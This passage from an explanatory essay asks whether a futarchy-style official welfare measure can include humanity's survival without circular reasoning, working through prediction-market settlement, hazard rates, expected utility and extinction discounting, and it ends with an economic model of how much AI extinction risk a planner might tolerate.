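# Can a measure of social welfare include humanity's survival without circularity?

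## Welfare measures, prediction markets and human survival

A welfare measure is a single official number meant to sum up how well a society is doing. One familiar example is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Governments publish and debate GDP, but they do not commit themselves to acting on it. Under some proposals, the state would adopt any policy expected to improve the official number. It would then have no formal reason to protect anything the number omits, and most people would want it to protect humanity's survival. Whether a welfare measure can include survival is partly a question about betting markets and partly a question about logic.

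### Measuring welfare and forecasting it

The economist Robin Hanson (2007) argues in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* that GDP is a crude but informative guide to how people are doing. He observes that nobody could tell a randomly chosen Ethiopian what to eat for lunch, yet it seems reasonably clear that Ethiopians are on average less satisfied with their lives than Swedes. Many of the uncertainties about individuals cancel out in an average over millions. Economists have also explored extensions of GDP that include lifespan, unpaid work at home, leisure and the environment, and a legislature could add happiness as measured by surveys.

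Suppose a policy would lengthen lives by a year and lower incomes by 2 percent. A government that tracks health and income separately would see one measure improve and the other worsen, and it could choose only by deciding, openly or not, how much income a year of life is worth. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson appeals to standard decision theory to argue more generally that people must combine all their values into a single scale if their choices are to be consistent.

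Statisticians measure welfare after the fact. They calculate GDP for 2020 from records of things that have already happened, and although the records contain errors, the figure can be right or wrong about those events. A minister who wants to know what a new tax would do to GDP in 2040 has no such records and needs a forecast. Forecasts and measurements are easy to confuse because they come in the same units. A forecast made today and a measurement made in 2041 can both estimate GDP in 2040, but the measurement requires someone to be alive in 2041 to make it.

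A measure that guides policy also has to look further than one year. Hanson's simplest suggestion is a discounted average of the square root of GDP over the indefinite future, with a discount of a few percent a year. If G₀ is this year's GDP, G₁ next year's and so on, that comes to

W = (1 − d) × (√G₀ + d√G₁ + d²√G₂ + …)

where d is a little below 1. With d at 0.97, a year three decades away counts about 40 percent as much as the present one, and a year a century away about 5 percent. The square root makes extra income count for less as a country gets richer: a rise from 100 to 144 adds as much to the total as a rise from 144 to 196. In the first version of the paper, from September 2000, Hanson used the logarithm of GDP, which has a similar effect.

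### Prices as estimates

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payment depends on a stated future event. It is also called an information market, event market or betting market (Hahn and Tetlock 2006). The simplest type of contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz 2004) calls this type "winner-take-all".

A contract that pays $1 if a certain bridge opens by the end of next year might trade at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40 percent expects the contract to bring in 40 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Another trader, who puts the chance at 20 percent, expects to gain on average by selling at 30 cents, which pushes the price down. When these pressures balance, observers can read the price as the traders' joint estimate that the bridge has roughly a 30 percent chance of opening on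 time. Settlement, the official finding of what happened, comes at the end of next year, and the contract's holders then receive their dollar or nothing.

In Hanson's construction, a bank can create the contracts by selling a pair for exactly $1, one that pays $1 if the bridge opens and one that pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one will pay, so the bank runs no risk. If the first contract trades at 30 cents, the second should therefore trade at about 70 cents.

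As evidence that market estimates are accurate, Hanson cites a comparison in which betting markets beat major national polls on US presidential elections 451 times out of 596, and another in which markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales 6 times out of 8. Hanson, who advocates using these markets, concedes that no study had directly compared them with panels of academic experts. Elections and printer sales are also questions that resolve soon and in public. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* concludes that prices usually lie close to the average belief among traders, though sometimes with a bias. One source of bias is that a dollar can be worth more to a trader in one outcome than in the other. For example, a shopkeeper who would be ruined if a bridge opened late might pay 75 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in that case, even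 if she thinks the chance is only 70 percent, because that is when she would need the money. Hanson mentions in a footnote that reading prices simply as probabilities neglects this.

A government choosing between policies needs a forecast of welfare under each one. Conditional markets supply these forecasts by cancelling all trades unless a stated condition is met. Suppose the legislature has scaled its welfare measure to run from 0 to 1, and a contract pays the measured value in dollars, so that a reading of 0.64 pays 64 cents. If the government is choosing between a rail network and a tax cut, an exchange opens two markets in this contract. One cancels all trades and refunds the money unless the government builds the railway, and the other does the same unless the government cuts the tax.

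A trader who pays 62 cents in the railway market gets her money back if the government cuts the tax instead. If it builds the railway, she keeps the contract, and a final reading of 0.70 earns her 8 cents. She can therefore ignore every future without the railway when deciding what to pay, so the price in that market estimates expected welfare given the railway, written E[W | railway]. Here E means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, and the bar means "given". If the price of the railway contract settles at 62 cents and that of the tax-cut contract at 57, traders expect the railway to leave measured welfare 0.05 higher than the tax cut would.

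Two contracts can give the same estimate without cancelled trades. One pays $1 if a party nominates a certain candidate and wins the election. The other pays $1 if the party nominates that candidate, whether or not it wins. If the first trades at 30 cents and the second at 50, the estimated chance that the party wins given the nomination is 30 divided by 50, or 60 percent. This is the definition of conditional probability, with prices in place of probabilities.

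Conditional prices have weaknesses that ordinary ones lack. Once the government builds the railway, the exchange cancels the tax-cut trades, and nobody finds out whether 57 was right. Hanson admits that a trader who thinks well of a proposal has little to gain by backing it if it is unlikely to be adopted, though he adds that there is always some chance of adoption. Conditional prices can also reflect correlation rather than cause. Shares in a company might trade higher on the condition that the board keeps its chief executive, because keeping him would suggest that the board knows something good about him. The shares could carry that premium even if everything the traders themselves knew about him was unfavourable. Hanson proposes either letting the informed insiders trade or using the prices to decide directly, within a short and definite period.

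### Futarchy

Hanson's name for a form of government in which citizens "vote on values, but bet on beliefs" is futarchy. Its core idea is to let market prices decide policy. Hanson recounts in *Merkle's Futarchy* that he made his paper on futarchy public in 2000 but didn't officially publish it until 2013.

Elected representatives first pass a law that defines the welfare measure and names the agencies that will measure it. Anyone may then propose a policy, perhaps for a fee. Traders bet on the measure in two conditional markets, one for the case where the proposal becomes law and one for the case where it does not. If the price with the policy is clearly higher than the price without it, the policy becomes law at once; otherwise existing policy stays in place. The exchange voids the trades in the market whose condition failed. The remaining bets stay open, possibly for many years, until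 the agencies publish the measure's value and the holders collect. Because the wait is long, Hanson would pay them in something that holds its value, such as shares in a broad stock index fund. If the agencies put welfare at 0.127, each contract would be worth 0.127 of a share.

Hanson's example of a cautious test for "clearly" is a price gap of at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. He would charge $100,000 to propose a policy and pay the proposer $1 million if it passed. Another market could veto a proposal if its prices implied that the policy would lower welfare under the legal definition in force a year later. This would give the legislature time to repair a definition that had produced an absurd result. The agencies would have to keep publishing figures under every superseded definition while bets on it remained open.

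Legislators under this system do not have to predict anything. If they want clean rivers, they include clean rivers in the measure and leave traders to work out how to get them. The time horizon is also a choice of values. An imagined ballot on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, includes options such as GDP over the next 4, 8 or 30 years and happiness as measured by a large survey. Components can also be hard to quantify. Hanson would let independent commissions rank city centres for beauty and comfort, and enter the median ranking in the measure.

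Hanson describes futarchy as "as yet untried" in *Futarchy*, a short statement of the idea. His proposal rests partly on the assumption that people can tell rich and happy nations from poor and miserable ones after the fact. Traders bet on the figures that agencies will publish, not on welfare itself, so a consideration that will never show up in those figures gives them no reason to move a price.

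### Extinction, risk and circular reasoning

Extinction means the end of humanity, with no judgement of its value. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses the phrase "a near-total loss of value", and writers disagree about exactly what qualifies. A named hazard is an identified source of extinction risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid. Total risk is the chance of extinction from any source, including unidentified ones. A welfare measure's survival term is the part that depends on whether humanity continues to exist.

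In principle, Hanson's simple measure already accounts for survival, because GDP would be zero in every year after extinction and this would lower the long-run average. But no agency would be left to publish the lower figure, and no trader would be left to collect on a bet. Hanson includes this problem in a list of thirty-three objections to his proposal, noting that a betting market can only give estimates conditional on its continuing to work and pay out.

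The other worry is circular reasoning, which assumes the conclusion it is meant to prove. Adding steps between the assumption and the conclusion does not fix this. For example, if someone argues that a witness is honest because the witness says so, the argument works only for people who already trust him.

Futarchy could become circular in this way. Suppose legislators who want a road define the welfare measure to include a large bonus only if the state builds it. Traders would have to agree that the road raises measured welfare, but their agreement wouldn't show whether the road is useful. Hanson raises this case himself and would have courts strike down definitions rigged this way.

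Mutual dependence is a different matter, and often harmless. Say that the price of bread, p, depends on wages, w, and wages depend in turn on the price of bread:

p = 10 + w/2
w = 4 + p/2

The price and the wage each depend on the other, but only a price of 16 and a wage of 12 satisfy both equations, p = 10 + w/2 and w = 4 + p/2. Repeated calculation approaches these values even from a wrong guess. A starting price of 0 gives a wage of 4, which gives a price of 12, then a wage of 10, then a price of 15, and so on. The loop is harmless because the 10 and the 4 bring in information from outside it, and because each round shrinks the error. If the equations were p = w and w = p, with no outside information, any equal price and wage would satisfy them, while p = w + 1 and w = p + 1 have no solution.

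Hanson's welfare measure can contain a harmless loop. It averages welfare over infinitely many years, so no agency could finish computing it. One of his solutions is to define total welfare now as a combination of this year's welfare and total welfare as it will be defined next year. Total welfare therefore appears in its own definition. Suppose this year gets a weight of 3 percent and next year's total gets 97 percent, every year's welfare is 0.6, and the definition never changes. Then W = 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × W, and the only solution is 0.6. If the present year had no weight, the equation would reduce to W = W, which is true of every number, so the agencies could not use it to determine total welfare.

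So a circular definition may or may not be sound. The blog post *More on Foreseeing Existential Risks* (2011), about a design modelled on futarchy, argued that any general judgement of existential risk already presupposes a view of existential risk, and that the official measure should therefore exclude continued existence. Is this circularity like the witness's or like that of the price of bread, and can the official measure include a term for humanity's survival?

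## The circularity argument and the four problems inside it

*More on Foreseeing Existential Risks*, posted on the Tehom blog on 22 June 2011, discusses Fairchy, the blogger's own variant of futarchy. Fairchy has an official welfare measure, which the blogger calls the "general utility metric", and citizens' reports of their own satisfaction are central to the system. The blogger wanted Fairchy to take existential risks into account and had already adapted one method for estimating them, Hanson's idea in *Refuge Markets* of letting people trade tickets to disaster shelters. The post explains why that method is not enough.

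### The argument step by step

Fairchy has to measure all significant existential risks, including those nobody has thought of when the system starts. A designer who listed every hazard known in 1900 would have left out nuclear war.

The blogger doubts that people will add the missing hazards as they discover them. Once the system is running, it will have many participants with their own interests, and they are unlikely to all agree to a redesign at once. Even a grave danger would not unite them. The blogger writes that, whatever a reader thinks about global warming, one side or the other resists measuring it properly. In a footnote, the blogger recommends designing the system as if the "dumbest, craziest, and evillest people" one knows will be using it.

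An earlier post on the same blog, *Disparate impact* (2010), gives a more specific reason to distrust redesigns. It considers proposals that change how much each citizen's welfare counts in futarchy's official measure. Some citizens expect to gain influence and others to lose it, so the effects roughly cancel in the total and the proposal might pass. The blogger feared that a series of such changes would end in oligarchy. A procedure for adding hazards would attract similar manoeuvres, since the owners of a dangerous laboratory and the people living next to it have opposite interests in how large the risk appears.

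So Fairchy needs a standing mechanism for adding hazards, and the 2011 post sets three requirements for it. People who would profit from making a risk look large or small must not be able to sway the result. The mechanism must spend enough on information to learn something, but never more than the expected value of perfect information, which is decision theory's term for how much better someone could expect to do by learning the truth before choosing. Finally, it must detect new hazards and pool what people understand about them, and for this the blogger suggests a market of the kind that futarchy uses.

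The blogger sees these requirements as circular. A mechanism that meets them seems to need an overall view of existential risk to separate serious new suspicions from idle ones, but that overall view is what the mechanism has to produce. The blogger asks how we can hope to measure the general risk if we cannot measure the specific ones. The post adds that continued existence could hardly be an issue in a prediction market, and that "for similar reasons" it cannot be part of the general utility metric.

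The phrase "for similar reasons" covers two different reasons. Ignorance about hazards would make a survival term inaccurate. Even if traders knew every hazard perfectly, the term would be impossible to settle because there would be no one to collect a bet. Solving one of these difficulties might not solve the other.

### The answers that the post rejects

People would rather live than die, so their satisfaction reports might bring their concern about extinction into the welfare measure. The blogger considers a version in which citizens tie part of their report to measures of existential risk. The blogger dismisses it as "no wiser than voting" and says it meets none of the three requirements, but doesn't go through them one by one.

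The missing steps are easy to supply. *Disparate impact* points out that no single citizen controls the outcome, so each does best by exaggerating the damage a proposal would do to him. An office reading the reports would struggle to tell a citizen with a well-founded fear from one who had misjudged the danger or one who hoped for compensation. Citizens also have little reason to study remote dangers, because one report among millions changes almost nothing. Hanson cites a finding that only 29 percent of American adults could name their congressman. A hazard that nobody has heard of doesn't make anyone less satisfied. Tying the reports to measures of risk would require someone to produce those measures first, which was the original difficulty.

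Ralph Merkle's scheme, which Hanson discusses in *Merkle's Futarchy*, has a similar weakness. Every citizen rates the year that has just passed, and the average rating, between 0 and 1, is that year's welfare. To include citizens who die, Merkle suggests asking them beforehand, which might work when deaths come one at a time. But in a year after extinction there are no citizens and no ratings, so the average is undefined. A citizen looking back on a year also has no reason to lower her rating for a catastrophe that nearly happened, unless she heard about it.

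The other rejected answer relies on what people would know shortly before the catastrophe. They could say whether they had seen it coming, and traders could have bet on their answer long before. The prices of those bets would give some indication of whether the official risk measures were missing something. The exchange could settle the bets in time, but winnings that arrive a few days before the end of the world are worth little more than none. People in shelters could spend theirs, but any shelter fails in some disasters; the blogger's example is an underground bomb shelter in a flood. For disasters that a shelter does withstand, the trade in refuge tickets already supplies an estimate, so bets on last-minute awareness add nothing.

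This objection is strongest for a sudden end. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a short post on GreaterWrong, notes that some catastrophes, such as a nuclear winter that leads to a cascade of failures, would take time to cause extinction, and that markets would probably, but not certainly, collapse. A trader with several years left might still want the money.

### Survival predicted by analysis

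After rejecting both answers, the blogger observes that people already know about many existential risks through analysis and logic, without any special mechanism. Astronomers, for instance, can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth without waiting for one to cause human extinction. The post therefore ends by putting survival back into the welfare measure as "analysis-predicted survival". It still excludes survival as an observed fact on which an exchange could settle bets. A few free parameters would remain, but the blogger regards these as preferences, which citizens could set through their satisfaction reports or something similar.

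The blogger thought the analysis would have to take place inside the decision system, through what he or she called "argument markets". The blogger did not want to leave it to experts, who are frequently wrong, or to any other "priesthood". Urging citizens to be rational would not help either, since nearly all of them think they already are.

This conclusion weakens the claim of circularity. If people can identify hazards by reasoning before they have an official figure for total risk, they have a starting point outside the supposed circle. Analysis does not, however, solve the problem that people cannot collect on a bet about extinction.

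### Four separate problems

The post combines two difficulties, and attempts to fix them introduce two more. First, people seem to need an estimate of total risk to find named hazards, and a list of named hazards to estimate total risk. Second, nobody can observe extinction or be paid for predicting it. Third, if officials respond by adding an estimate of survival to the welfare measure, they may take it from the same market in which traders are betting on the measure. Fourth, if they widen the term from extinction to existential catastrophe, its definition may already refer to the value that the measure is meant to capture.

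Three of these four problems involve circularity: between total risk and named hazards, between the market and its own estimate, and between catastrophe and value. The fourth is that no one can observe extinction, and changing a definition will not supply the missing observation.

### A bet that nobody can collect

Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Policy A gives welfare of 100 with a 1 percent chance of extinction, and Policy B gives 101 with a 5 percent chance. An exchange opens a conditional market for each policy, with contracts that pay the measured level of welfare.

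If humanity dies out, nobody pays and nobody collects. Traders therefore consider only the futures in which someone is left. In those futures A yields 100 and B yields 101, so the contracts trade at 100 and 101 and the government adopts B. Now count extinction as welfare of zero. The expected values are

A: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99
B: 0.95 × 101 + 0.05 × 0 = 95.95

and A comes out about three points ahead. B would be the better choice only if its extinction risk were below about 2 percent.

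This mistake is not circular. The traders may know the risks of 1 and 5 percent, and their prices may be correct estimates of welfare given survival. But the government needed an estimate that also included the futures in which humanity does not survive, and the contracts gave nobody a reason to produce one.

Experience will not correct the mistake either. Suppose the government adopts B, and one trader believes the risk is 5 percent while another believes it is zero. If humanity survives, both see welfare of 101 and receive the same payment. According to *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, anyone who bets on a greatly exaggerated risk gradually loses money, while anyone who underestimates the risk loses nothing until disaster strikes. Hanson trusts betting markets partly because people who wrongly think themselves experts eventually lose their money and fall silent, but here that happens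 only to people who worry too much.

Market estimates can be corrected for milder disasters. According to *Futarchy fix*, an online essay about flaws in Hanson's proposal, if money will be worth half as much in some outcome, the market underestimates the probability of that outcome by the same ratio. Conditional bets on the value of money reveal the ratio, which anyone can then use to scale the estimate back up. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance and would halve the value of money, a contract that pays a dollar if it happens should trade at around 2.5 cents, and doubling this recovers the 5 percent. But if the disaster would make money worthless, the contract trades at zero whether the chance is 1 percent or 5, so the probability can't be recovered from the price.

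In the discussion of that essay, one commenter suggests that ordinary futures prices might reflect the risk. If traders know of a 10 percent chance of extinction on a certain date, contracts for perishable goods delivered after that date should lose 10 percent of their value relative to those for earlier delivery. A reply points out that if prices don't reflect the risk, hardly anyone can profit from the error. A trader who sees the danger can only arrange their consumption slightly better, so traders have little incentive to correct the price.

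### Total risk and named hazards

The requirement to spend sensibly on information shows how total risk and named hazards depend on each other. Suppose officials are again choosing between policies A and B, with extinction counted as zero, but are unsure about B. They think its risk is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 9.5 percent, which averages 5 percent, and a study could tell them which. Without the study, they choose A and expect 99. With it, they would switch to B if its risk proved to be 0.5 percent, expecting about 100.5, and otherwise stay with A. The average is about 99.75, so the study is worth at most three-quarters of a point of welfare. But the officials already needed an estimate of B's risk to calculate how much to spend on estimating it.

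This dependence is real but mostly harmless. The first estimate can be rough, because it only has to be good enough to decide whether to commission a study, which then improves on it. It can come from accident records or the geological traces of past impacts, which are outside the loop, like the 10 and the 4 in the equations for the price of bread.

Officials can estimate total risk from named hazards without already having a view of the total. Suppose B's 5 percent consists of a 3 percent chance that nuclear war kills everyone and an independent 2 percent chance that an engineered plague does. The chance of escaping both is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95 percent. If an unnamed hazard adds another independent 1 percent, total risk is about 5.9 percent. The officials' figure is then too low, but they know that any error is likely to be in that direction, and the omission does not make their estimates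 for war and plague less accurate.

The post's argument is stronger for hazards that nobody has imagined. Officials cannot tell whether a danger they cannot describe has a 0.5 percent or a 9.5 percent chance of occurring, so they cannot work out what a search for it would be worth. They lack the evidence to do so, and avoiding circular definitions would not supply it.

### An estimate that settles its own bets

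Officials could correct the ranking of A and B by publishing a welfare figure that already accounts for risk. If humanity is still alive some time after the government adopts B, they would multiply 101 by the estimated chance of surviving the policy and pay traders according to the result. Hanson's remedy also includes estimated chances in the measure, as does the 2011 post, which uses predicted survival. Whether this works depends on where the officials get their estimate.

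Suppose they take it from the market itself. If B's contract trades at a price p and welfare given survival is 101, they infer that the chance of survival is p/101. The contract then pays

101 × p/101 = p

If the price is 95.95, the officials infer a 95 percent chance of survival and pay 95.95; if it is 50.5, they infer 50 percent and pay 50.5. In both cases they have again written down W = W, so nobody loses money and a trader who knows the true risk gains nothing by revealing it.

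An independent source removes this problem even if it gets only part of the weight. Let a panel of scientists put the chance of survival at 0.95, and let the officials average that figure with the one from the market. The contract now pays

101 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × p/101) = 47.975 + 0.5p

which equals the price only when p is 95.95. Someone who bought at 50 would receive about 73, so the price could not stay at 50. Traders now have a reason to work out what the panel will say. If the panel is wrong, though, the price will be wrong too.

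*Futarchy fix* reaches a similar requirement from the other direction. Since the market cannot wait for doom to happen, a slower but more trusted system has to judge the danger beforehand, for instance by estimating the death toll from nuclear missiles, plagues or asteroids. Bets on fundamental physics also need such a system, because a contract cannot depend directly on a property of a particle and has to depend on something like a peer-reviewed article that reports it. A commenter suggests requiring anyone who claims an existential risk to supply a short computer program that models the danger and fits the data so far, and anyone who disputes the claim to supply a rival program.

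The comparison with physics is a little too encouraging. A physics article normally rests on an experiment that other laboratories can repeat, whereas survival under policy B would be compatible with both the panel's estimate of 5 percent and a rival's 0.5 percent. An independent panel removes the circularity but doesn't provide an observation to test its estimate against. According to the essay, judging existential risk is hard, and a futarchy would start with a very minimal system and develop better ones over time.

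### Catastrophe defined by value

A survival term that covers only extinction leaves out some disasters that many people would consider about as bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, makes rebellion impossible, and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano prevents agriculture for decades and everyone dies. In their view, the regime did most of the damage, not the eruption. They therefore define an existential catastrophe more broadly, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They acknowledge that this definition depends heavily on the words "expected value", and by "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world.

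An official welfare measure is meant to state what people care about. If it includes a penalty for existential catastrophe, and existential catastrophe means a large loss in the measure, then the measure appears in its own definition. Suppose ordinary welfare stands at 100, and the law subtracts 30 points for an existential catastrophe, defined as an event that permanently lowers the measure by more than half. A regime then comes to power and permanently cuts ordinary welfare to 60. If officials rule that this is not an existential catastrophe, the measure falls to 60, a loss of 40 percent, which fits their ruling. If they rule that it is one, the measure falls to 30, a loss of 70 percent, which also fits their ruling. The same happens with any permanent loss of ordinary welfare between 20 and 50 points.

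These officials already know everything relevant about the regime, so more evidence would not help them. The legislature has to change the definition. It could count only the loss in ordinary welfare, before any penalty. The regime's 40 percent loss would then fall short of the threshold, and the answer would be no.

It could also use extinction as a benchmark. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explores definitions that count an event as an existential catastrophe if it is roughly as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. She specifies "premature" because humanity will die out eventually. Such a benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction would be very bad, and Greaves notes that this is controversial. The claim that it would be very bad follows naturally if the value of the future is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. It is less clear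 on "person-affecting" views, which, roughly, judge outcomes by whether they are better or worse for particular people, or on views that give strong priority to reducing suffering. Some people also hold that humanity's early disappearance would be good overall because humans harm other species.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend using the term "extinction risk" wherever it is enough, because everyone understands it. If a legislature followed this advice, the survival component of its measure would be based on a fact and defined without reference to welfare, but the legislature would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

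## How survival enters a utility function

Economists usually use expected utility theory to decide how much weight a risk deserves. They assign each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. The comparison that ranked policy A above policy B once extinction counted as zero was an expected utility calculation.

### Extinction as one outcome among others

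Utilities and probabilities are separate inputs, and a person can assess either without knowing the other. For example, someone can decide how bad it would be for humanity to die out in 2090 without knowing how likely that is. The 2011 post's charge of circularity concerned probabilities, so it doesn't apply to utilities. The theory takes probabilities as given, whatever their source.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The preferences are between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. First, she must be able to compare any two lotteries. Second, if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must prefer X to Z. Third, if she prefers X to Y, she must also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a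 coin toss between Y and Z. Fourth, if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z must be exactly as good to her as Y, a condition called continuity.

Given these conditions, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so setting extinction at zero is harmless in itself. It matters how far extinction lies below ordinary life, compared with how far ordinary life lies below a better one.

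Let X be a society with welfare of 101, Y a society with welfare of 100, and Z extinction. Continuity implies that some gamble between X and Z is as good as Y. If extinction has a utility of zero, that gamble gives a 100/101 chance of X, so a person with these utilities would accept an extinction risk of about 1 percent for one extra point of welfare. Anyone who finds that reckless can keep the theory and assign different utilities, such as 1,000,000 to Y and 1,000,001 to X, which reduce the acceptable risk to about one in a million.

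Some people would accept no risk of extinction for the sake of a better life, and so reject continuity. A government that gave survival absolute priority would have to impoverish everyone if doing so lowered the risk by one in a trillion. Welfare would matter only in choosing between policies with exactly equal risks, which would be rare because almost any policy, even a new port or a change to the school curriculum, might shift the risk slightly.

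A single official number also couldn't give survival such a priority over welfare. Each survival probability would need its own stretch of the number line, running from the worst level of welfare to the best, and no two stretches could overlap. Each stretch would then contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, but there are more probabilities than fractions, so they can't all have a stretch. Giving extinction a utility of minus infinity doesn't help either, because every policy with any chance of extinction would score minus infinity, and a 1 percent risk would tie with a 5 percent risk.

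### Welfare weighted by survival

Real policies affect many years, and extinction in one year removes the welfare of all the later ones. Let u be the welfare of each year in which humanity exists, and let h be the hazard rate, the chance of extinction in a given year if humanity has survived until then. If both stay constant, the chance that humanity still exists in t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. Counting the present year in full and discounting for no other reason, expected total welfare is

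S = u + (1 − h)u + (1 − h)²u + …

Everything after the first term is (1 − h) times the whole series, so

S = u + (1 − h)S, which gives S = u/h.

If the hazard rate is constant at h per year, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is 1/h years. With welfare of u per year, total expected welfare is u/h. Doubling the hazard rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year therefore halves the expected lifespan from 1,000 to 500 years and total expected welfare from 1,000u to 500u.

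The same formula gives the value of reducing risk. If the hazard rate will be 0.2 percent from next year onwards, reaching next year is worth 500u. A programme that cuts this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore adds 0.001 × 500u = 0.5u, or half a year's welfare. A permanent rise of 0.1 percent in yearly welfare would be worth the same. If the later hazard rate were only 0.1 percent, the same cut in this year's risk would add a full year's welfare, because reaching next year would be worth 1,000u.

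A constant hazard rate is a strong assumption. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has roughly one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, about as long as farming has existed. Uncertainty about the rate also matters. If officials think the permanent rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent, expected total welfare is the average of 1,000u and 10,000u, or 5,500u. If they instead divide u by the average of the two rates, they get only about 1,800u. That figure is too low because it doesn't reflect that most of the expected welfare comes from the safer of the two futures.

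### Extinction as a reason to discount

Economists commonly discount future consumption at the rate

r = ρ + θg

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The remaining term, ρ, is pure time preference, a lower weight on welfare merely because it comes later. If ρ is 2 percent a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts about half as much as an identical life that starts today. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey condemned this practice in 1928.

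The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, followed Ramsey except that it counted welfare in 2100 slightly less than welfare today, because there may be nobody alive to enjoy it. It therefore set ρ at 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 percent, and a life that starts in 35 years keeps nearly 97 percent of its weight.

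Stern and two fellow economists later formally defended this method. They imagine an impartial judge who must choose policies before finding out which member of society she will be. She can have an equal chance of being each person if the population is finite, but not if the generations are endless, because any equal chance above zero would add up to more than 1. The economists instead give each person the same chance on the condition that his or her generation comes into existence.

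For example, if ten billion people are born in every century that humanity reaches, and humanity has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving each century, the expected number of people, in billions, is 10 × (1 + 0.905 + 0.819 + …), or about 105. The judge has one chance in 105 billion of being any particular person born this century, and 0.905 chances in 105 billion of being any particular person born in the next. People in the next century get less weight only because they may never exist. The method requires the expected total population to be finite and assumes that a person's utility has upper and lower limits.

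Extinction discounting also answers an old objection to Ramsey. If the future is endless and every year counts equally, even a tiny permanent gain outweighs any sacrifice today, so each generation should save almost everything it earns. With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a permanent gain of one unit a year is worth only 1,000 units.

However, the defence covers only background hazards that policy can hardly affect, such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. Futarchy has to compare policies that do change the risk. If officials applied the Stern Review's 0.1 percent to every proposal, policies A and B would get the same survival weights, and B would again score higher because of its higher welfare. A treaty that halved the danger of nuclear war would get no higher survival weights than a policy that left the danger unchanged. For the survival weights to guide policy, officials need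 a separate hazard rate for each option.

### Counting survival twice

Because welfare stops at extinction, u/h already includes the loss of all later welfare. If a legislature added a bonus for survival because so much future welfare depends on it, it would count that welfare twice. With a later hazard rate of 0.2 percent, the safety programme above is worth 0.5u. A bonus of 500u for getting through the year would raise its apparent value to 1u. The state would then approve the programme even if it meant giving up 0.7u, which is more than the programme returns.

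A bonus for survival makes sense if it stands for something that yearly welfare leaves out. Growiec and Prettner observe in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that extinction would mean the loss of human history and heritage, which might make it worse than the loss of all lives. They also raise the opposite possibility, that present utility already reflects the expected value of the future. If a woman's satisfaction this year includes her hope that her grandchildren will do well, a measure that adds their welfare to her satisfaction counts part of their welfare twice, even without a bonus.

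Discounting can also count extinction risk twice, which undervalues the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) includes the fear of human extinction among the motives that may lie behind a discount rate. Officials who inferred a discount rate from people's choices and then multiplied by the chance of survival could therefore count the same risk twice. Counting a hazard rate of 0.1 percent twice cuts expected total welfare from 1,000u to about 500u.

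Hanson's discounted measure of GDP already counts extinction as a loss, but its discount of a few percent a year gives survival little weight. With a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.2 percent hazard rate, everything after this year is worth about 30u, compared with 500u without discounting. Cutting this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth about 0.03u. A legislature that found this too low should reconsider the discount rate before adding a bonus, because the discount rate makes the figure so small.

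### A ceiling on extinction risk

A legislature could cap extinction risk instead of weighing survival against welfare. It would rule out any policy with an extinction risk above, say, 1 in 10,000, and the state would choose the policy with the highest welfare from the rest. Legislators would not have to agree on a utility for extinction, and the rule would be easy to explain.

It would also produce odd results. It would ignore a risk of 1 in 10,001 but forbid a policy that cured every cancer if that policy carried a risk of 1 in 9,999. A hundred policies, each just under the limit, could together create a risk of about 1 percent. If the ceiling applied to total risk instead, humanity might already be above it. Under a ceiling of 0.01 percent a year, existing dangers of 0.1 percent a year would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

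The legislature would also have to justify its number. One way to find it is to ask how much risk a given benefit is worth, as when policy B's extra point of welfare justified a risk of up to about 2 percent. Growiec and Prettner do this on a much larger scale. Their example is transformative AI, meaning software that could do all economically valuable work better than people. They imagine a benevolent planner who can choose a world without it, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, or a world with it, where consumption might grow by 30 percent a year but there is a one-off chance p that everyone dies at once. If W₀ is discounted welfare without the technology and W₁ is discounted welfare with it when all goes well, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p)W₁ = W₀, so the highest tolerable risk is

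p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

Yearly utility in their model depends on consumption C, which they measure as a multiple of the subsistence level:

u(C) = (C¹⁻ᶿ − 1)/(1 − θ).

Here θ also measures aversion to risk. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C, which rises without limit. At θ = 1.5 utility cannot exceed 2, however rich people become, so there is less to gain by taking risks for growth.

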